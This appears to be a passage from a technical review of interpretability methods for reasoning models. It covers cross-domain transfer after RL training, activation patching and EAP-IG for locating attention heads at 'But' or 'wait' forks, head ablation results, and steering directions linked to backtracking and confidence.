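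Results for math and code are less consistent. Math training raised accuracy on code in the study by Huan and colleagues. In the study by Yin and colleagues, it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, transfer was stronger from math to code than from code to math. The math-trained model improved on six of seven code benchmarks, while the code-trained model improved on only two of four math benchmarks.

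Li, Pan and colleagues found slight harm in both directions when they started from the base version. The table gives averages over the benchmarks in each domain.

| Trained on | Math | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Math | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| All three | 49.8% | 73.6% | 49.7% |

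The choice of math problems had a large effect. The math row combines general problems with Countdown. Training on Countdown alone cut the code average to 29.6%, so it would be too broad to conclude that math training harms code.

One result directly links transfer to forking tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on math and tested it on LiveCodeBench. The runs that updated only the top 10% or 20% of tokens by entropy did better than the run that updated all of them. We would expect this if math and code share components at forks and low-entropy updates are mostly specific to math. But the evidence is smoothed accuracy curves, because the scores varied a lot during training. Longer answers could also explain some of the advantage, as they could on math.

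Transfer scores can also be misleading. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on math. Their RL-trained model scores 79.6 on this measure, while a model that imitated shorter solutions scores 741.5, even though it lost accuracy on code. The second score is high because the model's math gain was small and one planning benchmark rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Percentage-point changes for each domain are easier to interpret.

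### How similar the reasoning is

Math and code may transfer to each other because they involve similar kinds of steps. Hu and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and having GPT-4o label every step with one of eight types, such as planning, carrying out a step, considering cases or checking. They then compared how often each type occurred, using the Jeffreys divergence:

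$$J(P,Q)=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of type $i$ in the two domains. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. If planning makes up 20% of steps in one domain and 10% in the other, that type adds 0.07.

The divergence was 0.18 between math and code, 0.29 between math and knowledge tasks such as law and medicine, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. Two math benchmarks differed by 0.15 on average, and two code benchmarks by 0.14, so math and code are only slightly further apart than two math benchmarks typically are.

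This makes shared components in math and code more plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The traces came from a different model than the ones Hu and colleagues trained, and the tasks included no separate set of logic puzzles. The measure also ignores the order of the steps. Since it gives the same value in both directions, it can't explain why math training helped code more than code training helped math.

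### Why accuracy can transfer without shared components

A model can improve in a new domain just by learning to present its answers properly. Li, Pan and colleagues' puzzle average includes ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Training on code raised the base version's score on these puzzles from 0.27% to 31.2%, close to the 31.5% that the instruction-tuned version scored before any of their training. The same code training lowered the base version's accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 17.9% to 13.9%, so the apparent transfer from code to puzzles came entirely from the grid puzzles. On those, the model may mainly have learned to give an answer that the checker could read.

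Test conditions can also make gains look larger. Yang and colleagues measured a starting accuracy of about 40% on MATH500 for Qwen3-4B-Base, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model on the same problems. Some of the 18 to 26 points that Yang and colleagues' runs gained may therefore be accuracy the base model could already reach with a different prompt or sampling method. Formatting is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since Yin and colleagues still found fewer reasoning errors after training.

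Persistence can transfer as well. If math training made a model less likely to stop after its first answer, the model would also check its programs more often, and some would improve. The training might have changed components that promote the token that ends an answer, while leaving the heads that produce "But" after a mistake unchanged.

Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on chat prompts rather than math or code datasets. Instead of a checker, they used a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. HumanEval rose to 82.3% and MATH500 reached 79.2%, almost the same as the 82.9% and 79.8% after math training. Training on 1,000 prompts for 15 rounds was enough to reach 83.5% on HumanEval. The prompts covered many subjects and may have included some math and programming, but such a fast gain suggests that the model was mostly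 learning to use abilities it already had.

*REASONING GYM* similarly reports that training on games raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points even though the model did poorly on the games, so skill at the games can't easily explain the gain.

It would also be useful to include a model trained on chat. If chat training strengthens a head at math and code forks as much as math training does, the head's growth is not specific to learning math. To control for response length, the researcher can compare the models' accuracy at the same token limit and check how often each model reaches that limit.

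### What to expect from the components

If shared components explain the transfer, the asymmetries in accuracy should also appear in the strengthening. A simple way to compare them is to divide the strengthening that one domain's training causes in another by what the second domain's own training achieves:

$$R_k(d\to e)=\frac{S_k(d,e)}{S_k(e,e)}.$$

For the invented head, math training achieves 0.02 at logic sites and logic training achieves 0.36, a ratio of 0.06. At math sites, logic training achieves 0.25 and math training achieves 0.30, a ratio of 0.83. Yang and colleagues' accuracy gains give ratios of 0.12 from math to logic and 0.94 from logic to math. A small denominator distorts the ratio, as a small math gain distorted the index above, so the ratio is only useful when the denominator is clearly larger than the difference between seeds.

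| Finding in accuracy | Prediction if shared components explain it | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Math improves with logic training | Logic training strengthens the components that act at math forks | Those components don't change, or chat training changes them just as much |
| Logic improves little with math training | Math training strengthens components at logic forks much less than logic training does | Math training strengthens them about as much |
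| Math helps code more than code helps math | The ratio is higher from math to code than from code to math | The ratios are equal or reversed |
| Training only on forks helps more on LiveCodeBench | It strengthens components at code forks more than training on all tokens does | The strengthening is the same and only the answers are longer |

Evidence against the second prediction would not rule out sharing. Solving a knights-and-knaves puzzle requires both detecting a contradiction and tracking what follows if A is lying. Math training might strengthen a shared head that detects contradictions at logic sites too, while the model still fails because it tracks the cases incorrectly. Accuracy would then be asymmetric even though the strengthening was not, because the shared head would not be what limits accuracy on logic puzzles.

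## Locating the attention heads and neurons that act at a token

Comparing trained models depends on $E_k$, the effect of one component at a site. To measure it, a researcher chooses a quantity to explain and finds a second run in which that quantity differs. The researcher then scores each component by its contribution to the difference, keeps those with the largest scores, and checks them by switching them off.

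### Patching at one site

At the example site, a good quantity to explain is the gap in log-probability between "But" and "So":

$$G=\log p(\text{But})-\log p(\text{So}).$$

The gap is −0.51 in the base model, which gives the two words probabilities of 30% and 50%, and 2.14 in the trained model, which gives them 85% and 10%. The gap is more informative than the probability of "But" alone because a component that favours every word that can begin a sentence raises both terms equally and so does not change the gap.

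The second run needs a similar text that gives the model no reason to write "But". Suppose the trained model has just read this:

> Solve 3(x − 3) = 2x − 1. Expanding gives 3x − 3 = 2x − 1, so x = 2.

In the contrasting text, the expansion is correct:

> Solve 3(x − 3) = 2x − 1. Expanding gives 3x − 9 = 2x − 1, so x = 8.

The two texts differ in only two digits, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. If $G$ is 2.14 after the mistake and −2.08 after the correct step, the difference to explain is 4.22.

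The components found depend on the choice of contrast. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give the example of a task in which a model must name the person who receives something. Swapping the names can make different heads appear necessary than changing the sentence template does.

Activation patching measures each component's share of the difference. The researcher runs the model on the contrasting text and stores every component's output. The model then reads the original text again, but with one component's output $z_k$ replaced by the stored output $z'_k$:

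$$E_k=G(\text{original text})-G(\text{original text, with }z_k\text{ replaced by }z'_k).$$

If replacing one head's output lowers the gap from 2.14 to 1.10, its effect is 1.04, about a quarter of the difference.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a precise way to locate the attention heads that act at a token. The method replaces one head's output at one position, just before the matrix that converts it into an addition to the residual stream, and leaves all other heads, positions and MLP blocks to run as usual. One control takes the replacement from a text that follows the same rule but has different tokens, to measure how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens. The other replaces the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

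Patching a head tests different things at different positions. Patching it at the full stop before "But" tests what the head contributes directly to predicting "But". Patching it at the wrong digit tests whether the head processes the mistake in a way that later positions use.

The same method works for neurons, but one run per component soon becomes too many. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has more than half a million neurons.

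### Estimating many effects from gradients

A gradient gives the approximate effect of a small change to every component at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses this to score edges, the connections through which one component's output becomes part of another's input. As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out, even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. EAP scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

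$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_v L.$$

The first factor is the change in $u$'s output between the original and contrasting texts. The second is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $v$'s input on the original text. With $L=-G$, a positive score means that replacing $u$'s contribution to $v$ would lower the gap.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two outputs. Suppose a head's output is 10 on the original text and 0 on the contrasting one, and the gap rises with the output until it reaches 5 and then levels off. Replacing 10 with 0 would lower the gap by 5, but EAP gives the head a score of zero because the gradient at 10 is zero.

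Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over blends of the two texts:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings (the lists of numbers the network starts from) of the original and contrasting texts. The input to $v$ is $z_v$, and $m$ is the number of blends. The last blend is the original text, and the earlier ones are closer to the contrasting text. If the head's output in the example changes in proportion to the blend, then with $m=5$ the gradients are taken at outputs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gap rises at the first two and is flat at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is 4, compared with a true effect of 5.

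Adding the scores of all the edges that leave a component gives an estimate for the whole component. The calculation also works for neurons, where $z_u$ comes from a single number. Keeping the scores for each position separate would show whether a component acts at the fork or at the earlier mistake.

On six simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from actual patching, and EAP scores always correlated less. On the names task, however, with the gap between two names as the measure, EAP-IG found circuits that recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour, while actual patching soon found circuits that recovered more than 80%. It is therefore best to use EAP-IG to shortlist components and then patch them to check their effects.

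### Keeping components and checking them

Researchers usually rank components by the absolute value of their scores, since a head that suppresses "But" is as much a part of the mechanism as one that promotes it. But a fixed cutoff can be misleading. Sheng and Fu trained small transformers to predict steps in proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Two RL-trained versions appeared to share many of their top ten heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. A study should therefore keep every component's score as well as the list of those above the cutoff.

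One check is to keep only the selected components and replace everything else with its output on the contrasting text. If the gap is then $g$, the faithfulness of the selection is

$$\frac{g-G_{\text{contrast}}}{G_{\text{original}}-G_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

In the example, a gap of 1.50 would give $(1.50+2.08)/4.22$, or 0.85, which is the level that Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

The opposite check is to switch off only the selected components, which should affect the behaviour in question more than others. Sheng and Fu did this with components that their model used for proofs with several rules but not for proofs with one rule. Accuracy fell on the proofs with several rules and was largely preserved on those with one.

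Switching off a head or neuron can mean setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or replacing it with its average over other texts (mean ablation). Mean ablation removes only what is specific to the current text. Zero ablation also removes the average, so if later layers rely on that average, zeroing a head can damage the model even when the head has nothing to do with the fork. Mean ablation avoids this but needs a suitable set of texts to average over, which is hard to find for long reasoning traces.

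### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to study how training changes the heads involved in math. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose circuit on AIME 2024 problems contained 56 heads. They built a circuit for each trained version, keeping the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then filtering out weak ones, and counted the heads that were absent from the original circuit:

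| Training | New heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

Distillation and supervised fine-tuning mostly added heads to the existing circuit. About two-thirds of the original heads remained after distillation. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them remained until the end of training.

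Under GRPO, by contrast, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, which Park and colleagues rebuilt every 100 steps. The number of new heads rose and fell with the model's reward, and many that joined early later dropped out. They interpret this as a search that tests heads and keeps the useful ones. But small changes in the weights would also move a head in and out of the circuit if its score were close to the cutoff, even if its function barely changed. In Llama-3.2-1B, heads also came and went under GRPO, but many more of them were active after step 500.

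Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero and evaluating the models again. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024. "Reasoning heads" are the ones that appeared with training, and the last row uses heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Heads set to zero | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
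|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 53.3% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Heads only in the original circuit | 30.0% | 53.3% | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| TriviaQA heads | 0% | 50.0% | near 0% | 20.0% |

In the distilled 7B model, however, removing the reasoning heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%, and removing either of the other two groups helped about as much. Park and colleagues suggest that some new heads disrupt the model's reasoning. The increase could also be due to chance, because it amounts to only four of the benchmark's 30 problems. At 40% accuracy, the standard error for a single attempt at 30 problems is about 9 percentage points. On the other three benchmarks, removing the reasoning heads changed this model's accuracy by less than 4 points.

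In the distilled 1.5B model, removing the reasoning heads lowered accuracy, but removing the TriviaQA heads reduced it to zero. The TriviaQA heads may be necessary for writing any sensible text. A fall in accuracy after removing a head therefore isn't enough to show that the head has a special role in reasoning.

Park and colleagues also made heads stronger or weaker in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by multiplying their outputs:

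| Change | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 38.5% | 56.0% |
| Supervised heads × 0 | 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Supervised heads × 1.3 | 0% | 37.3% | 58.2% |
| GSM8K GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3% | 42.1% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3% | 30.1% | 60.2% |

Halving the GSM8K heads cut AIME accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised MATH accuracy from 56% to 63%. Strengthening the same heads (last row) also cut AIME to 3.3% and raised MATH, which makes it hard to accept Park and colleagues' conclusion that these heads help with AIME at the expense of other problems. The AIME drop is three problems, while the MATH gain from halving is 35 out of 500 and so much less likely to be chance. Almost any disturbance to these heads may change how the model writes its answers.

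The word "new" may be misleading for the supervised heads. The unmodified scores in their row are those of the original model, so the ablation seems to have removed heads from a model without the supervised training. If so, the heads were essential before they entered the circuit, and training changed their role or score but did not create their function.

A more basic obstacle to applying these results to forks is that the circuits describe the opening of an answer. For a trained model, the original text began with words such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the contrasting text began like the untrained model's answer, for example "To determine the molecular". The heads that distinguish these texts may mainly control the style of the opening, and may have no effect on "But" after a wrong equation.

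### Moving a head's output between two models

Patching can also use two models that read the same text. Copying one head's output from the RL-trained model into the original model shows how much of the training's effect that output can reproduce.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 models in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes a long trace before its answer. In no-think mode, the chat template inserts an empty block in place of the trace, and the model answers directly. Zhu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO in no-think mode only. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its use of words such as "wait" and "actually" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer.

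They suspected that training was bringing back the model's existing thinking mode. To test this, they found the direction in which the original model's internal activity moves when it switches from no-think to thinking mode. The shift $\alpha$ measures movement in this direction, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the full difference between the modes.

The original model then read fixed answers, and at every position Zhu and colleagues replaced one head's output with that of the same head in the trained model. The head's patching effect is

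$$\frac{\alpha(\text{original model with one head patched})}{\alpha(\text{RL-trained model})}.$$

Head 19 in layer 18 had an effect of 44% in the 8B model and 37% in the 4B model. In the 1.7B model, head 13 in layer 19 had an effect of 54%. The ranking used 30 of the answers, and the effects on the other 60 were almost the same, at 44%, 37% and 56%. The second measurement is a useful check because the largest of several hundred noisy measurements is usually too high and would usually fall on new answers.

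These percentages need not add up to 100%, because several heads may carry the same signal or one may cancel another. The effects of all the patched heads added up to 250% in the 8B model. In the 1.7B model they added up to −40% because some heads had large negative effects.

The heads with the largest effects were among those that attend most to the empty block. Zhu and colleagues ranked heads by how much they attend to the block and stopped the top 5% from attending to it. This moved the original 8B model 78% of the way to thinking mode, while doing the same to random heads moved it 3%. Much of the change from training therefore passes through heads that detect which mode the model is in.

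Zhu and colleagues also linked the change to accuracy. They took eight directions that distinguish the two modes in nearly every layer and, while the trained 8B model wrote its answers, replaced its activity along them with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain from training. The reverse exchange raised the original model's accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%, recovering half the gain. When they instead used the eight directions along which activity varies most, the exchanges removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. This is good evidence that the mode signal matters for accuracy, but the experiment tested directions across the whole network, not single heads.

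For a study of forks, the quantity to measure is the gap between "But" and "So". If $M_0$ is the base model and $M_d$ the trained one, head $k$'s share of the change at a site is

$$C_k=\frac{G(M_0\text{ with head }k\text{'s output from }M_d)-G(M_0)}{G(M_d)-G(M_0)}.$$

At the example site, the denominator is $2.14-(-0.51)=2.65$. If patching one head raises the base model's gap from −0.51 to 0.55, the head's share is 0.40. The ratio is meaningful only where training clearly changed the gap, so it suits high-divergence sites, whereas patching within one model works at every fork.

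$C_k$ is also different from the strengthening $S_k$, which compares a head's effect in the two models. Suppose training leaves a head's output unchanged but alters a later MLP block so that it responds more strongly to that output. The head then has more influence on "But", so $S_k$ is positive, but $C_k$ is zero because there is nothing new to copy. Conversely, a head's output may change only because earlier layers send it something different. For a layer with original weights $W_0$ and weight change $\Delta W$, Zhu and colleagues split the change in output into two parts:

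$$W_0(x'-x)+\Delta W\,x'.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the layer's inputs in the original and trained models. The first part comes from earlier layers and the second from the layer's own training. To support a claim that RLVR strengthened a particular head, a study should report both.

### Contrasting two kinds of text

*CircuitLens* needs neither a contrasting version of each text nor a second model. To find its 46 heads, it set each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting two kinds of text. One was a set of 50 Olympiad-style problems and the other a set of 50 one-step sums. If $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ are the increases in loss on the hard and easy sets, the head's score is

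$$s=\Delta_r-0.5\,\Delta_t.$$

The score includes a subtraction because heads that matter for one set tend to matter for the other, with a correlation of about 0.75. A head with increases of 0.30 and 0.10 scores 0.25, while a head with increases of 0.40 and 0.50 scores 0.15, although the model depends on it more. The same 47 heads were selected in all three rounds, each of which used different problems. The researchers dropped one of these, in the first layer, because its score was 4.8 times the next highest and removing it made the model worse on both kinds of text.

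The method gives repeatable results, but the heads it finds may be quite general. Zeroing all 46 heads cut the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.20% to 0.23%. Two RL-trained versions lost slightly more, 86.0 and 84.2 percentage points. The model therefore already depended on these heads before RLVR. Without them, it often failed to produce a readable answer, so they may be needed to write mathematics of any kind.

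The paper's correction for length is useful for comparing domains, though the paper used it to adjust problem scores and not to choose the heads. The researchers scored each problem by taking every selected head's largest output anywhere in the text and averaging over the 46 heads. Longer problems have more positions at which a large output can occur, and the score had a correlation of 0.568 with length. The researchers fitted a line to the score against the logarithm of length and kept only the part of the score that the line did not explain, which reduced the correlation to 0.013. A study of forks would need the same correction if it took the maximum over a trace instead of measuring at single sites, since code and math traces may differ a lot in length.

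At forks, the contrast should be between doubting sites and the control sites described earlier:

$$s_k=E_k(\text{doubting sites})-w\,E_k(\text{control sites}).$$

The weight $w$ should be 1 here, not 0.5. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.50 at doubting sites and 0.48 at high-entropy sites where the model is only choosing between phrasings. With $w=0.5$ it scores 0.26 and looks like part of the mechanism for doubt, but with $w=1$ it scores 0.02. A head that detects the chat mode could easily show this pattern, and it might appear to be shared by math, code and logic because the same template begins every trace.

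### Using the same text for both models

When two models read different texts, a difference in their components may come from the texts. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a version of EAP to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model read the beginning of its own answer, and the answers were matched for length. Connections between layers were generally stronger after training. But the trained model's answers may also have contained more checks or harder calculations, and the scores were averaged over many tokens, so we can't tell what happened at any one token.

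The base and trained models should receive exactly the same tokens up to the fork. A trace from either model may be unlike anything the other would generate. Taking half of the traces from each model and reporting the results separately would show whether the source of the traces affects the results.

Finding a contrasting text is harder. EAP and EAP-IG both need one that is aligned with the original (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). The one-line equation above was easy to correct without changing its length, but correcting a mistake in a 5,000-token trace may require rewriting everything after it. Loose matching doesn't seem to work well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied head outputs from a step-by-step solution to one word problem into a direct answer to another, matching positions by part of speech. Its "margin recovery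 ratio" averaged only 0.096 over 32 cases.

One solution is to use only forks where the mistake is recent and changing one or two tokens corrects it. Another is to use the base model as the contrast, since the token positions always match when both models are given the same trace. EAP-IG would then have to be modified, because it blends the input embeddings of two different texts and here there is only one. Hanna and colleagues tested a variant that blends the components' outputs instead. This variant performed about as well as EAP-IG but took longer, and it could be adapted to blend the outputs of components in the two models.

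### Measuring many sites

Results from one fork may depend on the wording of one trace, so the study needs many forks. Patching 784 heads at 2,000 sites takes about 1.6 million runs for each model. EAP-IG with five blends takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes, plus a run on each contrasting text. Directly patching a shortlist of 30 heads adds 60,000 runs, which is manageable.

The words also vary from site to site. To compare "But" in math with "Actually" in code, the researcher can replace the two words in the gap with two sets of words:

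$$G=\log\sum_{v\in D}p(v)-\log\sum_{v\in C}p(v).$$

$D$ contains words that introduce doubt, and $C$ contains words that continue the reasoning. At the example site, "But" and "Wait" have a combined probability of 50% in the base model and 90% in the trained one, so the gap rises from 0 to 2.20. The sets must be the same in every domain, and the function labels are still necessary.

Park and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores, which stops positive and negative effects from cancelling but makes a head with large random effects look important. A signed average can instead hide a head that matters. If a head raises the gap by 1 at half the sites and lowers it by 1 at the rest, its signed average is zero even though it has an effect at every site. Reporting both averages would reveal such a head. The researcher should rank the heads on some traces and measure them on others,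 as Zhu and colleagues do. Sites from the same problem should stay together in this split, because they are likely to have similar contexts.

### Effects that begin earlier or appear later

The change that makes "But" likely at the fork may occur at a much earlier token. Attention layers store a key and a value for each token. Later positions use the keys to determine where to attend and the values as the information to bring forward. Training can alter what the model stores at the wrong digit and leave the processing at the fork almost unchanged. In that case, patching heads only at the fork would show where the information arrives but not where training changed the model's processing.

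Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested this by swapping the stored keys and values between fine-tuned models and their original versions. They used three models and 12 kinds of training, none of them RLVR. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's stored values, habits such as always answering in German generally carried over, but skills such as extracting records from text mostly didn't. A few positions had most of the influence, many of them in the system prompt and chat template. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding about the empty block, and it means a change at a fork could start thousands of tokens earlier.

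The same swap can be done at a fork. The base model predicts the next word using the trained model's stored keys and values for the whole prefix. If the base model's gap rises from −0.51 to 1.60, about 80% of the change comes from how the trained model processed earlier tokens. Swapping one stretch of the prefix at a time would show whether the template, the mistake or something in between matters most.

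Other effects appear only after the fork. A head might have little influence on whether the model writes "But" and a large influence on whether it then finds the error. To test this, the researcher can fix the word "But" and let the model continue with and without a patch to the head at that position only. A labeller who doesn't know which continuations had the patch can count how many correct the equation. Even with 50 continuations of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points when half of them succeed, so the test is practical for a few heads but not for all 784. Tracing effects to the final answer requires even longer continuations, which leave more room for unrelated mistakes.

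## What happens inside a model before it writes "wait" or "but"

Patching a head at a fork measures how much that head contributes to "But" without identifying the information it contributes. Researchers have looked for that information mostly at "wait" and similar words, usually by studying directions in the residual stream rather than single components. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the stream, and steering adds a multiple of it to the stream while the model writes. If steering makes "wait" more frequent, later parts of the network must respond to that direction.

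Much of this research uses models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models learned to imitate traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Studying them can show how a model comes to write "wait", but not what RLVR does to a model.

### A direction that leads to backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked, meaning that it left a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try something else. Both models then read the same traces. From each model's activity, the researchers computed a difference of means:

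$$v=\operatorname{mean}_{D_+}(h)-\operatorname{mean}_{D}(h).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $D$ is the set of all sampled positions, and $D_+$ is the subset shortly before backtracking. If $D_+$ makes up a share $f$ of $D$, then $v$ equals $1-f$ times the difference between the mean of $h$ over $D_+$ and its mean over the remaining positions. Subtracting the mean over all positions instead of the remaining ones therefore shortens $v$ without changing its direction. Steering replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

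The direction worked best when it came from layer 10 of 32 and from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Those tokens are usually near the start of the previous sentence. In the earlier math trace, where "3x − 4 = 2x + 1, so x = 5" precedes "But", the window would fall roughly on "− 4 = 2x +", which includes the wrong number.

The directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to use information that the base model already had.

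The base model's activity clearly distinguishes text that comes before backtracking from other text, which is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The null result in the base model is harder to interpret because the measure counts only "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss cases where the direction made the model reconsider in other words.

Another test used the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. This shows which words the direction promotes directly. The base model's layer-10 direction didn't promote "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 direction therefore seems to carry something more abstract than a word, and later layers seem to convert it into "wait".

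The direction is an unreliable sign of backtracking. It was present throughout the traces, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals. Random noise also made "wait" more common, though much less so than the direction did, so any steering experiment needs a noise control.

### Features just before "wait"

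In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for separate signals in the same pair of models. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream after layer 15. The crosscoder describes the activity of both models with a shared list of 32,768 features, most of which are zero at any one position. Each feature has a separate direction in each model.

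To find the features that matter for "wait", they stopped each trace just before the word and measured $M$, the total probability of all its spellings. As in edge attribution patching, they then used a gradient to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would lower $M$:

$$\hat m_j=f_j\,(v_j^\top\nabla_h M).$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $v_j$ is its direction in the distilled model. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the probability of "wait" rises by 0.03 per unit along its direction, its estimated contribution is 0.06. The researchers averaged these estimates over 620 traces and kept the features with the 50 most positive and 50 most negative averages.

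The features that promoted "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But" themselves. Those that suppressed it were more varied, and many were active where the model was starting again or finishing, such as one that responded to the full stop at the end of the reasoning. Training apparently created features of both kinds, since the crosscoder assigned some of each to the distilled model alone.

The researchers then steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, on one problem asking for three primes that sum to 100. Several features that promoted "wait" made the model write "WaitWait…" over and over, and steering against them removed the word. Other features changed what the model did next. One made it return to its starting approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and a third made it recall irrelevant facts.

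These interventions were strong, since a strength of 1.5 means that the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the model's own activity at that position. Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features at this strength during the first 100 tokens of steering, on 100 MATH-500 problems where the unsteered model had scored 81%. The three features that normally suppress "wait" gave accuracies of 79% to 84%. The one that promotes it reduced accuracy to 61%, although the median answer became 45% longer. More signs of reconsidering didn't mean better reasoning here, but a disturbance this large could harm reasoning in many ways.

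The two studies probably captured different stages of the same process. Ward and colleagues measured activity about a sentence before the model changed course, while Troitskii and colleagues measured it at the last token before "wait", when the model may already be preparing to write the word.

### Confidence and backtracking

Low confidence in an answer is one plausible signal for backtracking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They looked at "answer proposals", sentences where a model reaches an answer and could stop. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

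The table shows how often the next word after a proposal was "wait", "but", "hmm" or one of four similar words, leaving out the last proposal in each trace. AIME, GSM8K and OMEGA contain math problems, GPQA-Diamond contains science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Dataset | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 76.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| GSM8K | 40.6% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
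| OMEGA | 68.6% | 63.0% | 71.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.1% | 64.2% | 78.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.2% | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| All | 60.6% | 52.2% | 61.8% |

Backtracking words therefore followed at least half of these proposals overall, but only about 40% on GSM8K, the easiest set. After the last proposal in a trace, the pooled figure was below 2% in each model.

The researchers computed two directions by difference of means. For the commitment direction, they subtracted activity at earlier proposals from activity at final ones. For the confidence direction, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted activity at low ratings from activity at high ones.

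Both directions changed the probability of a backtracking word. In Olmo 3, steering one way rather than the other changed it by 58.5 percentage points with the confidence direction and 55.6 with the commitment direction. The confidence direction also moved the ratings by 4.7 points, while the commitment direction moved them by only 1.1. The other two models showed the same pattern. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the best layer for confidence.

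The logit lens helps explain the difference. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction ran from words such as "flawless" to words such as "questionable". The commitment direction ran from "However" and "But" to the marker that closes the reasoning. The commitment direction seems to act on the words that continue or end a trace, whereas the confidence direction represents something closer to an assessment of the answer.

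Confidence also tends to rise as a trace goes on, so the direction might represent only position. When the researchers balanced the high- and low-confidence examples by position, the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking, which largely rules out that explanation.

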